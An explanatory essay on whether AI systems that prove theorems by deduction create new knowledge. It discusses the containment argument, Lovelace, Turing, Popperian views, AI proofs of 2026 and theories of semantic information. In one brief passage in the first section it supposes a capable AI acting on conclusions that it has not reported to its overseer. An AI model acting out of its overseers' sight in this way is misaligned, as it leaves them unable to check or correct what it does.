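# Whether deductive discovery by AI counts as new knowledge, and why it matters for alignment

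## Deduction, knowledge and what AI systems now prove

Deduction is inference in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Mathematicians reason this way when they prove a theorem, and in 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had tried for decades to prove. Deduction has long puzzled philosophers because a valid deduction never goes beyond what its premises already settle, yet people learn things from proofs. Some people now conclude that an AI system that only deduces creates no new knowledge, since its results were already contained in the material its makers gave it. The puzzle also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. A system that works out consequences faster than the people responsible for it may act on conclusions that none of them has reached.

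### Proof and knowledge

A deduction is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A valid deduction can still reach a false conclusion if a premise is false. For example, "all metals sink in water" and "potassium is a metal" together imply that potassium sinks in water, but potassium floats, so the first premise is false. In most everyday inference, even true premises don't guarantee a true conclusion. A doctor who infers an infection from a patient's fever may reason well and still be wrong.

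Premises entail whatever must be true if they are true, whether or not anyone has noticed it. For example, the axioms of arithmetic, which mathematicians accept without proof, entail a great many facts about whole numbers that nobody has ever thought of. Deduction is the step-by-step process of working out what premises entail. Unlike entailment, it takes time and needs a person or machine to do it, and it may stop before reaching a given fact.

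A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary published proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in, so a program can check all of it. People and AI systems write and check formal proofs in programs called proof assistants. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) explains that one of these, Lean, is both a programming language and a proof checker. The user states the theorem in Lean's language, with every term defined exactly, and then builds an argument that Lean accepts or rejects. Lean certifies the statement only as written, so somebody still has to judge whether it expresses what its author meant.

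On the traditional definition, knowledge is justified true belief: a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has good grounds for believing it. Philosophers have disputed this definition since 1963, when Edmund Gettier described people who meet all three conditions by luck and do not seem to know. The definition is still good enough to show that a person can accept a set of axioms without knowing everything they entail. A schoolchild may accept the axioms of arithmetic and never have heard of some theorem they entail. She has no belief about the theorem, so she does not know it. A gambler who bets on the theorem because he likes the sound of it has a true belief but no justification, so he does not know it either.

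### Two kinds of uncertainty

People can fail to know something for different reasons. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates this with a computer running a program that the observer knows. She may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss she did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, because she cannot work out how the coin landed just by thinking and has to look.

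Now suppose the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. The observer again does not know the output, but this time she needs no further observations, because the definition of π fixes the digit. She has just not done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from what one already believes, and thinking alone could remove it. Most practical cases involve both kinds of uncertainty. An engineer who doubts that a bridge will carry a load may lack measurements of the steel and may also not have worked out what her existing measurements imply.

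### Finding and checking

"Thinking alone could remove it" leaves out how much thinking that takes. For example, arithmetic fixes the prime factors of 8051, which are 83 and 97. Someone who tries the primes in order will fail twenty-two times before reaching 83, while someone who is given both factors can check them with one multiplication. Someone who notices that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², can also factor it at once as a difference of two squares, (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). So how hard a consequence is to find depends partly on the reasoner's methods.

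With four digits the search takes a few minutes by hand. Every two extra digits make trial division take about ten times as long, while schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes only about n² steps, so doubling the digits quadruples the work. The fastest known factoring method for ordinary computers needs very roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, according to Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. That is faster than trial division but still out of reach for large enough n. The encryption scheme RSA depends on this gap between multiplying and factoring. Nobody has proved that a fast factoring method is impossible. In November 2026 rumours spread that RSA had been broken, but Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that the claims were false.

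Computer scientists call a computation feasible when the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, is the standard example of infeasibility. The distinction is crude, since a method that took n^10000 steps would count as feasible and one that took 1.00000001^n steps would not, although the second would be much faster in practice. Aaronson accepts this objection but defends the distinction because polynomial methods have usually turned out to be usable and exponential ones usually have not. The classification also stays the same under almost any change in the machine's design or the way the input is written down.

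Proofs have the same gap between finding and checking, as Kurt Gödel pointed out in a letter to John von Neumann in 1956. A computer could in principle determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system by checking all 2^n strings of n binary symbols. For n = 1000, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search ended. Gödel also saw that there was no obvious way to rule out a much faster search. If one existed, he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, except for choosing the axioms.

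Gödel's challenge is close to what computer scientists now call P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can feasibly be checked can also feasibly be solved. Nearly all specialists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in that answer at 96%. It had been 97%, fell to 95% when AI systems refuted a related conjecture, and rose to 96% when they proved another. He learned of both results by reading about them, but he was revising his estimate of a purely logical fact.

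### Two results of November 2026

Pagel compares the way AI systems find proofs to the work of a research team. The systems start from results in the literature, choose a line of attack and divide the problem into smaller claims, which they try to prove one by one, rather than running through every string of symbols. Many attempts run at once, and some agents supervise others and drop the attempts that lead nowhere. In November 2026 such systems settled the exponent of matrix multiplication and supplied the main ideas for a linear-time spanning tree algorithm. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, came in the same month.

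A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The textbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so a large matrix can be split into four blocks, and each doubling of n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. This reduces the number of multiplications to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It cannot be less than 2, since the product has n² entries. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

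By August 2026 the best upper bound on ω was 2.37117. In October OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, by proving that methods approaching 9/4 exist, without constructing any. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave an explicit algorithm. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, so ω is 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the textbook exponent of 3 gives a trillion operations, 9/4 gives a billion, and 2 would have given a hundred million.

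The November theorem concerns arithmetic circuits, which are computations built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Any such circuit that multiplies n-by-n matrices needs at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications and divisions, not counting additions and subtractions. Earlier lower bounds were only constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², and the constant doesn't affect the exponent. The proof, as Maier outlines it, is by contradiction. A faster method would let someone compress a certain kind of computing network repeatedly, until it fell below a minimum set by a separate theorem. OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in Lean. The formal version leaves out division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that, for number systems such as the reals, divisions can be removed without changing ω.

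The proof surprised Bill Gasarch, a complexity theorist. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he wrote that after October he had expected either a further improvement or a long stretch without one, and that such a stretch would have inclined him to think 2.25 was optimal. It had not occurred to him that someone might prove it. He also noted that the theorem does not cover Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits, so a faster method at that level remains possible.

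The other result is about finding a network's minimum spanning tree. Given some towns and the price of laying a cable between various pairs of them, this is the cheapest set of cables that connects them all. An algorithm runs in linear time if its work grows in proportion to the size of the network. A randomised algorithm had already achieved this, but the best deterministic one, which makes no random choices, was slower than linear by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network a computer could store. Closing that gap was an open problem for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) closed it on 23 November in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They credit OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas, which they describe, in a passage that Aaronson quotes, as "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human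 intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

### Three questions

The definitions of a matrix and of multiplication fixed the value of ω long before 2026. Was the conclusion still informative, and if so, what did it add to premises that already entailed it?

Another question is who knows the result. Khanna, Putterman and Song worked through the spanning tree argument until they could present it themselves. A reader who trusts Lean's check of the proof that ω is 9/4 has good grounds for believing the result but may have no idea why it is true. It is harder to say whether the system that produced the proof knows anything, since the traditional definition of knowledge requires a belief.

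An overseer is the person or system responsible for judging whether an AI system's output or behaviour is acceptable. If the system gives the factors of 8051, the overseer can check them by multiplying. Many of a capable system's conclusions will be harder to check, and the system may act on some of them without reporting them. Even if we settled whether deduction is informative, the overseer would still need a way to handle both cases.

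## The claims that AI cannot create knowledge

The claim that machines cannot create knowledge predates the first electronic computers by a century, and people have meant different things by it. Some think a machine can only give back what people put into it. Others accept that a machine might prove a new theorem but doubt that it could come up with a new theory, explanation or question. The AI proofs of 2026 refute some of these claims but have little bearing on others.

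### The containment argument

The most sweeping claim rests on the containment argument, which has three premises:

1. An AI system's inputs fix its output.
2. Inputs that fix an output already contain it.
3. Anything that known material already contains is not new knowledge.

If an AI system's inputs are known material, its output is never new knowledge. The inputs include the program, the training data, the user's instructions and anything the system looks up while it works.

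Some people argue specifically that a machine cannot create knowledge by deduction. In an online debate about the philosopher Karl Popper, one participant asked whether a computer that derived theorem after theorem from a set of axioms would be learning. Another replied that pure deduction is "not learning", because the axioms already contain all the consequences. On this view, all the machine's knowledge comes from its programmers.

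It is roughly right that the inputs fix the output, since a program gives the same output whenever it runs on the same inputs, including any random numbers it uses. But language models choose their words partly at random, and random numbers are hardly known material. Nor does anyone know the training data in the usual sense. *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) estimates that the latest models of early 2024 were trained on about 13 trillion tokens (roughly, words), which would take one person more than 164,000 years to read. Even if each piece of the data were known to somebody, the argument would still depend on what "contain" means.

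"Contain" could mean "entail". In this sense, inputs do contain the outputs they determine, since a full description of a program and its inputs entails the output. But then known material can contain things that nobody knows. The definitions of a matrix and of multiplication always entailed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, but until the autumn of 2026 many researchers thought it was 2.

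"Contain" could also mean that somebody already knows the thing. In that sense, what known material contains is trivially not new, but inputs do not contain everything they determine. A large number determines its factors, but a person types it into a factoring program because she does not know them.

On a more charitable reading, known material contains only what people could easily derive from it. The third premise is then somewhat plausible, since someone who adds up a column of published figures has not discovered much. But the second premise fails, because inputs can determine an output that is extremely hard to work out, as an RSA key determines its own prime factors. Specialists had the ingredients of a linear-time spanning tree algorithm for decades without putting them together.

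So no single reading of "contain" makes both premises true. The argument sounds convincing because the word means "entail" in one premise and "already know" in the other. A defender could claim instead that a valid conclusion adds no semantic information, meaning that it rules out no possibilities the premises left open, but this would not show that anybody knew the conclusion. Nor would the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information the data carry about their source.

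If the containment argument were right, mathematicians would not create knowledge either. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes from assumptions that already entailed it, and few people would say that he added nothing. But the participant who called deduction "not learning" argued that someone who derives 2 + 1 = 3 from axioms discovers nothing new, whereas working mathematicians also find new ways to think about the axioms, decide which consequences are worth publishing, and choose between proofs.

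This is a fair description of mathematicians, but relying on it means giving up the containment argument. The question is then whether AI systems make such choices too, and they make at least some of them. The systems Pagel describes choose which approaches to pursue and which to abandon. Developers shaped the standards behind those choices, but that doesn't disqualify the choices, since teachers and colleagues shape a mathematician's standards too.

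### Originating and predicting

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She argued that it could follow a piece of mathematics but not anticipate mathematical truths, because it carried out steps that a person had already worked out and written down. She still expected it to help with discovery, since mathematicians would see their subject in a new light once they had rearranged it to suit the engine.

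An AI proof refutes Lovelace's claim if we extend it from Babbage's engine to machines in general. Nobody could have written out the steps that lead to the exponent 9/4, because nobody knew them. Developers wrote a training procedure, which produced a system whose methods they had not specified. If telling the system to find a proof counts as ordering what it did, the claim survives, but it no longer rules out machines finding things that we don't know, which it was meant to do.

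Alan Turing discussed Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought that people who found this impossible were assuming that when a fact enters a mind, all its consequences enter with it, a mistake to which he said philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. The same confusion between what facts entail and what someone already knows makes the containment argument look sound. Turing did not expect to convince his critics, who would credit the surprise to a creative act of his own rather than to the machine. They would have had a point, since dice surprise people too, and a proof that survives checking is better evidence than surprise that a machine has created knowledge.

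Lovelace had in mind a machine that follows explicit instructions. Language models learn from text instead, and Felin and Holweg, who study management and strategy, argue that this kind of learning cannot produce new knowledge either. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, so its outputs reflect the patterns in what people have already written. It can say the same thing in endless new ways, which Felin and Holweg call "translation generalized". People, by contrast, form causal theories, sometimes despite the available data, and then gather new data. The Wright brothers broke the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew which experiments to run. Felin and Holweg think that language models have nothing comparable and that any real novelty the models produce is therefore a fluke.

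They illustrate this with an imaginary language model from 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo, trained on every scientific text up to then. Nearly all of these texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and many support this with careful and accurate predictions of how the planets move. If asked about Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun, the model would call it delusional. It would probably describe more favourably the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent astronomer whose writings on the subject were popular. According to Felin and Holweg, a language model's only access to the truth is through how often people have stated it.

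The 2026 proofs refute a good part of this. Felin and Holweg wrote that language models repeat the wording of reasoning they have seen rather than reasoning on the spot, and cited experiments in which models did much worse on familiar puzzles after small changes in wording. But the models could not have repeated these proofs, because no one had written them before, and a long argument in which every step holds is not a fluke. The matrix multiplication result is particularly hard to reconcile with the story about 1633, since a system that could only repeat the prevailing opinion would have given the exponent as 2.

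However, mathematics is a favourable case for AI, because a system can test a claim by trying to prove it, and a proof assistant will reject a bad proof no matter how many books state its conclusion. Proof alone could not have shown that the Earth moves. That also took observations, and people who thought them worth making. The proofs are therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems can form causal theories and design experiments to test them. Felin and Holweg were also writing about the systems of their time, and they allowed that later ones might reproduce the kind of reasoning they considered human.

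*Large language models and scientific discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) also traces what models can do back to human writing. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle, but a year or so later language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne argue that this was because people had written more about the altered puzzle or had corrected the models by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning. That may explain the improvement on a puzzle that people discuss online, but it can't account for a proof that nobody had written. Their other argument is about how science works in its early stages. When physicists who study gravitational waves decided to ignore a fringe paper, they relied mostly on tacit knowledge that they had picked up by talking to each other. Language models don't have access to those conversations, even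 if they can produce new proofs.

Felin repeated his view in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short essays. He called AI backward-looking "by construction" and pointed to a way of testing the 1633 story. Researchers at the University of Zurich have built language models called Ranke-4B, each trained only on books and newspapers from before a cutoff date between 1913 and 1946. Because the models were not trained on later discoveries, researchers can test whether they arrive at any of them. A success would be strong evidence against Felin's view, but a failure would be weaker evidence for it because the models are small by current standards.

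In the same collection, Felipe Csaszar, another strategy researcher, replied that people also learn only from past experience. He thinks AI systems can get beyond their data by searching through huge numbers of possibilities, having several agents challenge each other's assumptions, and combining language models with other kinds of reasoning. AI systems found the 2026 proofs in a similar way. Felin can still say that people act on the world to get data that did not exist before, but an AI agent can do this too once it can run programs or operate instruments.

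### Explanations and questions

Popper held that people arrive at scientific theories by guessing and then looking for what is wrong with the guess, not by deriving them from data. The physicist David Deutsch builds on this and gives explanation the central place. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* summarises his view of creativity as the ability to produce new explanatory ideas that past experience does not predict. Some followers of Popper compare guessing and criticism to biological evolution, in which variation and selection produced the eye, which embodies knowledge about optics that no designer put there. On this view, a machine that created knowledge would have to generate guesses, criticise them and build on the ones that survive. A computer that listed the consequences of some axioms in order would do none of this.

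But the systems behind the 2026 proofs did not list consequences in order. Their trial and error looks a lot like conjecture and criticism, so a Popperian has some reason to say that they created mathematical knowledge. Deutsch could object that creating knowledge requires explanation, since a proof may establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, saying that an argument is not a proof unless it gives people insight.

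Deutsch also thinks that no behavioural test can identify a machine with general intelligence, because an observer who sees only what a program does cannot tell how much of the knowledge it was given and how much it created. If he is right, no proof an AI system produces could show on its own that the system is creative. But the system's outputs couldn't show that it isn't creative either, so critics would have to look at how it works. The difficulty is also less serious for a famous open problem than for an ordinary conversation, because the developers cannot have put in an answer that nobody had. They may have put in most of the methods, but human mathematicians get most of their methods from the literature too.

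People sometimes cite Deutsch for a stronger claim than he makes. In *Deutsch Files III*, a recorded conversation, the interviewer mentions a journalist who quoted Deutsch as saying that Popper proves AI cannot be superintelligent. Deutsch denies it and adds that whenever someone is said to have proved something, we should ask what they proved it from. He expects people to build machines that think, so a proof produced by AI could count only against the idea that current systems create nothing, not against his general view.

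Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, is more interested in who asks the questions than in how machines reach their answers. *The Einstein AI model* (Wolf, 2025) describes how he had always been an excellent student who could guess what the examiners would ask. When he started a PhD, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher, because he could not invent anything that was not already in a book and found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are building very good students. They measure progress with hard exam questions that have definite answers, whereas Copernicus made his breakthrough by questioning what all the textbooks said.

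Wolf gives two other examples. Einstein took as an axiom that the speed of light is the same for all observers, which went against common sense. Biologists had long seen CRISPR as an immune system in bacteria when Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. By comparison, Wolf writes, language models fill in the gaps between things people already know.

Wolf said in advance that an AI proof would not change his mind. He was fairly sure that AI would soon produce at least one formal proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work, but he compared this to a brilliant move in the board game Go. He compared an Einstein-level breakthrough to inventing Go, as he also did in Fortune (2025). In mathematics, such a breakthrough might connect two previously unconnected fields and so open up a new one.

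The 2026 proofs are thus what Wolf predicted, and they don't refute his main claim. His remark that language models had not generated any new knowledge may have been reasonable in early 2025, but the proofs make it false now. His standard is also so high that nearly all working scientists would fail to meet it, including, by his own account, Wolf, who estimates that science sees one or two such breakthroughs a year. A system could fail to meet that standard and still add a great deal to what people know.

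By early December 2026 Felin, Deutsch and Wolf do not appear to have commented publicly on that autumn's proofs.

### New knowledge or new concepts

The blogger Andy Masley thinks AI can obviously create knowledge in the literal sense. He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how many pieces of avocado toast from restaurants in Washington, DC would cost as much as renovating the city's Union Station. Claude answered about half a billion and gave its sources. The premises looked sound and Masley believed the conclusion, so he now had a justified true belief that probably no one had held before. He points out that he could have got the same result by doing two Google searches and dividing.

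This refutes the claim that AI can never produce new knowledge. But the claim was not very interesting, because new knowledge in this sense is so easy to produce. Even a fact that anyone could have worked out in a minute may be new if nobody had done so. Critics who are unimpressed by the avocado toast must want something more than a new justified true belief.

Masley suggests that people who say AI cannot create knowledge really mean that it cannot create new concepts, and he has some sympathy for this view. He finds it hard to imagine a language model inventing negative numbers if its training data contained no hint of them. Aschieri's *What Is Creativity?* similarly distinguishes "analytic" intelligence, which solves problems by analysing and modifying known concepts, from "synthetic" intelligence, which makes new concepts that are general and worth having in their own right. Aschieri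 thinks the leading AI models have plenty of the analytic kind. *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI made a similar concession before the Riemann proof, saying that his company's model was not building new branches of mathematics.

The critics' best argument is that nobody can deduce which axioms, concepts or questions to choose. Mathematicians spent some two thousand years trying to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. The postulate amounts to saying that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point outside it. In the nineteenth century they found that geometries without it are just as consistent as Euclid's. The other axioms therefore don't settle whether the postulate holds, and somebody has to decide which geometry to study. Gödel also made an exception for the choice of axioms in his letter to von Neumann.

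A good definition makes proofs shorter and easier to find, and suggests questions that nobody would have thought of in the old terms. It does not let mathematicians prove anything about the old concepts that they could not have proved without it, because they can always replace the new word with the longer phrase it stands for. Axioms entail infinitely many theorems, nearly all of them dull, but they do not determine which ones are worth proving. For the major results of 2026, people had done most of the work of choosing concepts and questions before AI was involved. They had defined the exponent of matrix multiplication, posed the spanning tree problem and decided that both mattered.

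The argument is right about deduction, but AI systems do more than deduce, so it does not follow that machines cannot choose axioms, concepts and questions. A finished proof is a deduction, but searching for one involves many guesses about what might work. The proof of a famous conjecture used to be good evidence of conceptual progress, because people seldom managed one without inventing new ideas. Évariste Galois, for instance, developed the idea of a group while working out which equations can be solved with roots. Mathematicians will have to judge case by case whether this still holds when an AI system finds the proof. A clever idea that solves one problem, such as finding spanning trees in linear time, may or may not be a concept that others can use.

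Machines have also invented mathematical concepts, though modest ones. In the 1990s Simon Colton wrote a program called HR that altered and combined known concepts and kept those that scored well on measures of interest. It produced the refactorable numbers, which are whole numbers divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by six. Colton published the idea in 1999, although two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990. Colton wrote the measures of interest himself, but he had not thought of refactorable numbers. A program can therefore produce a concept that its programmer did not have, although producing an important one is harder.

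The demand that AI produce great concepts and questions is partly new. Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had obtained with Claude's help and which ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a conversation less than a week later in which a fellow researcher told him that AI was incapable of real creativity, and that this was why no AI had come up with a question to rival the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström accused him of moving the goalposts.

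The accusation is fair against anyone who used to say that AI could not solve hard open problems and now says that solving them was never the point. It does not apply to Wolf, who set his standard before the proofs arrived. It applies partly to Felin and Holweg. They can still argue, as they did in 2024, that formulating a problem takes a higher form of intelligence than solving one, but they can't keep the claim that language models do not reason.

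Häggström also objects to the test. A question becomes as prestigious as the Riemann hypothesis only after mathematicians have spent years on it, and by his reckoning the best AI models have been capable of independent research in mathematics for less than a year, so almost by definition no AI system could have passed. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and David Hilbert put it on his list of problems for the new century in 1900. The lack of a great question from AI is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot ask one.

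Wolf proposed a fairer test, which is to give a model a recent discovery that it could not know about and see whether it asks the right questions. This also works for older discoveries if the model's training data ends before they were made. Another fairer test is whether mathematicians want to use the definitions and conjectures that AI systems come up with on the way to a proof, which they will find out over the next few years.

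## Whether a valid conclusion adds information

Defenders of the containment argument can still claim that a valid conclusion adds no information to its premises. Philosophers debated this claim long before computers existed. Whether it is true depends on how we define information, and it is true under the best-known definition of a statement's content.

### Valid or useful

The American philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel stated the puzzle in a 1934 logic textbook. An inference is valid only if its premises contain the conclusion, and useful only if the conclusion differs from the premises. Since a conclusion contained in the premises cannot be new, no inference can be both valid and useful. D'Agostino (2013), in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, traces the debate from that textbook onward. In the 1970s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka said that any clever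 freshman could raise the problem, and called it a "scandal of deduction".

John Stuart Mill had made a related charge in *A System of Logic* (1843). He objected that the syllogism "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal" assumes what it is supposed to prove, because nobody is entitled to say that all men are mortal unless they are already sure that Socrates is. He thought the real inference happens earlier, when people who have seen many men die come to expect that others will. They record that inference as "All men are mortal", and when they use the syllogism they are only reading that record.

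Mill's charge is plausible when people reach a general statement by looking at instances, but they often accept one on other grounds. A clerk who reads that everyone hired before 2020 gets an extra day's leave can accept the rule without thinking about a particular colleague, and then work out that this colleague gets the extra day. Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime covers numbers nobody has ever considered.

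The philosophers of the Vienna Circle, who published a manifesto in 1929, wanted to show that deduction adds no information. They held that we learn facts about the world only from experience. Mathematicians do not do experiments, yet their results seem certain, so the Circle concluded that mathematics contains no facts about the world. Carl Hempel defended this view in 1945. "This figure is a right triangle" entails "this figure is a triangle", which only repeats part of the premise. Hempel thought that all mathematical proofs are like this and that none goes "one iota" beyond its assumptions. He allowed that a theorem may still be "psychologically new", since we may not have noticed that the assumptions contained it.

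Hintikka joked in reply that this would turn mathematics into a kind of therapy that helps people see what is already in front of them. Hempel's triangle is a poor guide to proofs in general, because anyone who understands the premise sees the conclusion at once. Thousands of people understood the definitions behind the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, but nobody saw that it is 9/4. If every reasoner misses the same consequence, individual psychology is unlikely to explain it.

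Michael Dummett thought that philosophers who defend deduction tend to offer "too strong a justification". They say that anyone who recognises the premises as true has thereby recognised that the conclusion is true. In that case, anyone who accepted the axioms of a theory would know all its theorems, and mathematicians would only have to write them down. Dummett wanted an account that explains both why a valid conclusion must be true if its premises are and how deduction can extend our knowledge. Hempel explains the first well, but his only explanation of the second is that people fail to notice what their premises imply.

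Duncombe, in *The Scandal of Deduction and Aristotle's Method for Discovering Syllogisms*, tries to solve the problem by denying that a useful inference needs a new conclusion. Aristotle described a method that starts from the conclusion and searches for premises. Someone who wants to show that every biologist is a scholar looks for a term that connects the two, such as "scientist", and then argues that every biologist is a scientist and every scientist is a scholar. The argument is useful to her even though she already had the conclusion.

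Many proofs are like this. Many mathematicians already believe the Riemann hypothesis, which no one has proved, but a proof would still teach them that it follows from the axioms. With ω, the value itself was also new. Duncombe is right that deduction has uses other than producing something new, but we still need to explain the cases where it does.

### Semantic information

In the early 1950s Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap gave Hempel's claim an exact form. Claude Shannon's theory of communication, then a few years old, measured how efficiently people could transmit messages, regardless of what the messages meant. Bar-Hillel and Carnap wanted to measure content, so they defined a statement's semantic information by the possibilities it rules out. "It will rain and be windy tomorrow" rules out more than "it will rain tomorrow", so it carries more information.

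A statement carries −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the probability that it is true before anyone has learned anything relevant. A statement with an even chance of being true carries 1 bit, one with a one-in-four chance carries 2 bits, and one that is certain carries none.

For example, let P be "Ann is in the office" and Q be "Bob is in the office", and suppose the four possible cases are equally likely.

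| Ann in (P) | Bob in (Q) | P or Q | P or not-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true |
| yes | no | true | true |
| no | yes | true | false |
| no | no | false | true |

"P or Q" rules out only the case in which both are away. Its probability is 3/4, so it carries −log₂(3/4), or about 0.415 bits. "P or not-Q", which is equivalent to "if Bob is in, so is Ann", rules out only the case in which Bob is in without Ann, so it also carries about 0.415 bits. Together they rule out both cases in which Ann is away, leaving a probability of 1/2, so they carry 1 bit. This is more than twice 0.415 because, once "P or Q" has ruled out one case, "P or not-Q" rules out one of three remaining cases instead of one of four, which adds about 0.585 bits.

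The two premises entail P. On its own P carries 1 bit, but it rules out only cases that the premises already rule out. Its probability given the premises is 1, so it adds 0 bits to them. This holds for every valid inference, because a valid conclusion is true in every case that the premises leave open. The theorem that ω is 9/4 adds 0 bits to the definitions of a matrix and of multiplication, just as "this figure is a triangle" adds 0 bits to Hempel's premise.

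So Hempel was right, if information means semantic information. That definition clearly explains why deduction is safe, but it does much less to explain why anyone bothers with it. D'Agostino shows this with a bet on a hard sudoku. A player wins one euro if she names the digit that belongs in a certain cell and loses a million if she gets it wrong. The digits already on the grid entail the answer, so by Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure she has all the information she needs and should take the bet. That might be good advice for a logically omniscient player, who believes everything her beliefs entail, but a real player should refuse unless she has time to solve the puzzle.

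Contradictions also cause trouble, because they rule out every case and so carry the most semantic information. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this, saying that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, would avoid the result by counting only true statements as information. But people often cannot tell whether a long list of premises is true, or even consistent, so on either definition they may not know how much information they have.

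### Surface and depth information

Hintikka thought this ignorance was a reason to change the definition. He was concerned with first-order logic, which deals with "all" and "some" and with relations such as "is taller than". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is a logical truth, so no program can calculate the semantic information of every such statement. Hintikka called measures that nobody can calculate "well-nigh absurd", because people want a concept of information partly to review what they know.

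He therefore defined a measure that a program can calculate. It works roughly as follows:

1. Limit how many individuals a description may consider in relation to one another. "Everybody has a parent" considers two, a person and that person's parent.
2. List all the kinds of world that someone could describe within that limit. Hintikka called these descriptions constituents, and they do the same job as the four rows of the table above. Any statement within the limit amounts to saying that one of certain constituents is true.
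3. Cross out the constituents that are obviously inconsistent, which a program can find by checking whether their parts fit together.
4. Share out the probability among all the constituents that are left, and measure information as before. This gives surface information. Some of these constituents are also inconsistent, but not obviously so. Giving them a probability of zero yields depth information, which is the same as semantic information.
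5. Raise the limit by one, so that each constituent divides into several more detailed ones. If all the detailed versions of a constituent turn out to be obviously inconsistent, cross out the original as well.

Deduction rules out possibilities that were never real, which Hintikka calls "merely apparent" in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*. Suppose four constituents look possible and equally probable, a premise rules out one, and one of the remaining three has a hidden inconsistency. A conclusion that rules out the inconsistent one reduces the apparent possibilities from three to two, which adds 0.585 bits of surface information. It adds no depth information, because the inconsistent constituent was never possible.

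Raising the limit far enough will expose any inconsistent constituent, but no program can work out in advance how far that is. *Formulas of first-order logic in distributive normal form*, a thesis from the University of Cape Town, shows that the vast majority of constituents are inconsistent.

*Towards Depth-Bounded Natural Deduction for Classical First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2021) gives an example of the kind of proof that Hintikka counted as informative. In the example, coloured arrows connect some points. Wherever a red arrow runs from one point to another, two green arrows also lead from the first to the second through a third point. Wherever there is a green arrow, there is a route of two blue arrows in the same way. If the start of a blue arrow has ink on it, so does the end. The conclusion is that the same is true of red arrows.

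The proof starts with a red arrow from *a* to *b* and assumes that *a* has ink on it. There is a point *c* with green arrows from *a* to *c* and from *c* to *b*, so there must be a point *d* on a blue route from *a* to *c* and a point *e* on a blue route from *c* to *b*. The ink spreads from *a* to *d*, then to *c*, *e* and *b*. No premise mentions more than three points, but the proof uses five. For Hintikka, the proof is informative because it brings in new individuals.

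However, *The Scandal of Deduction* (Sequoiah-Grayson, 2008) reconstructs the measure in detail and concludes that it fails, mainly because it covers only some of the inferences that involve relations. It assigns no surface information to inferences in propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". Every row of a truth table, such as the one for Ann and Bob, is a real possibility, so there are no merely apparent possibilities to cross out. The conclusion that Ann is in the office therefore adds 0 bits of both surface and semantic information.

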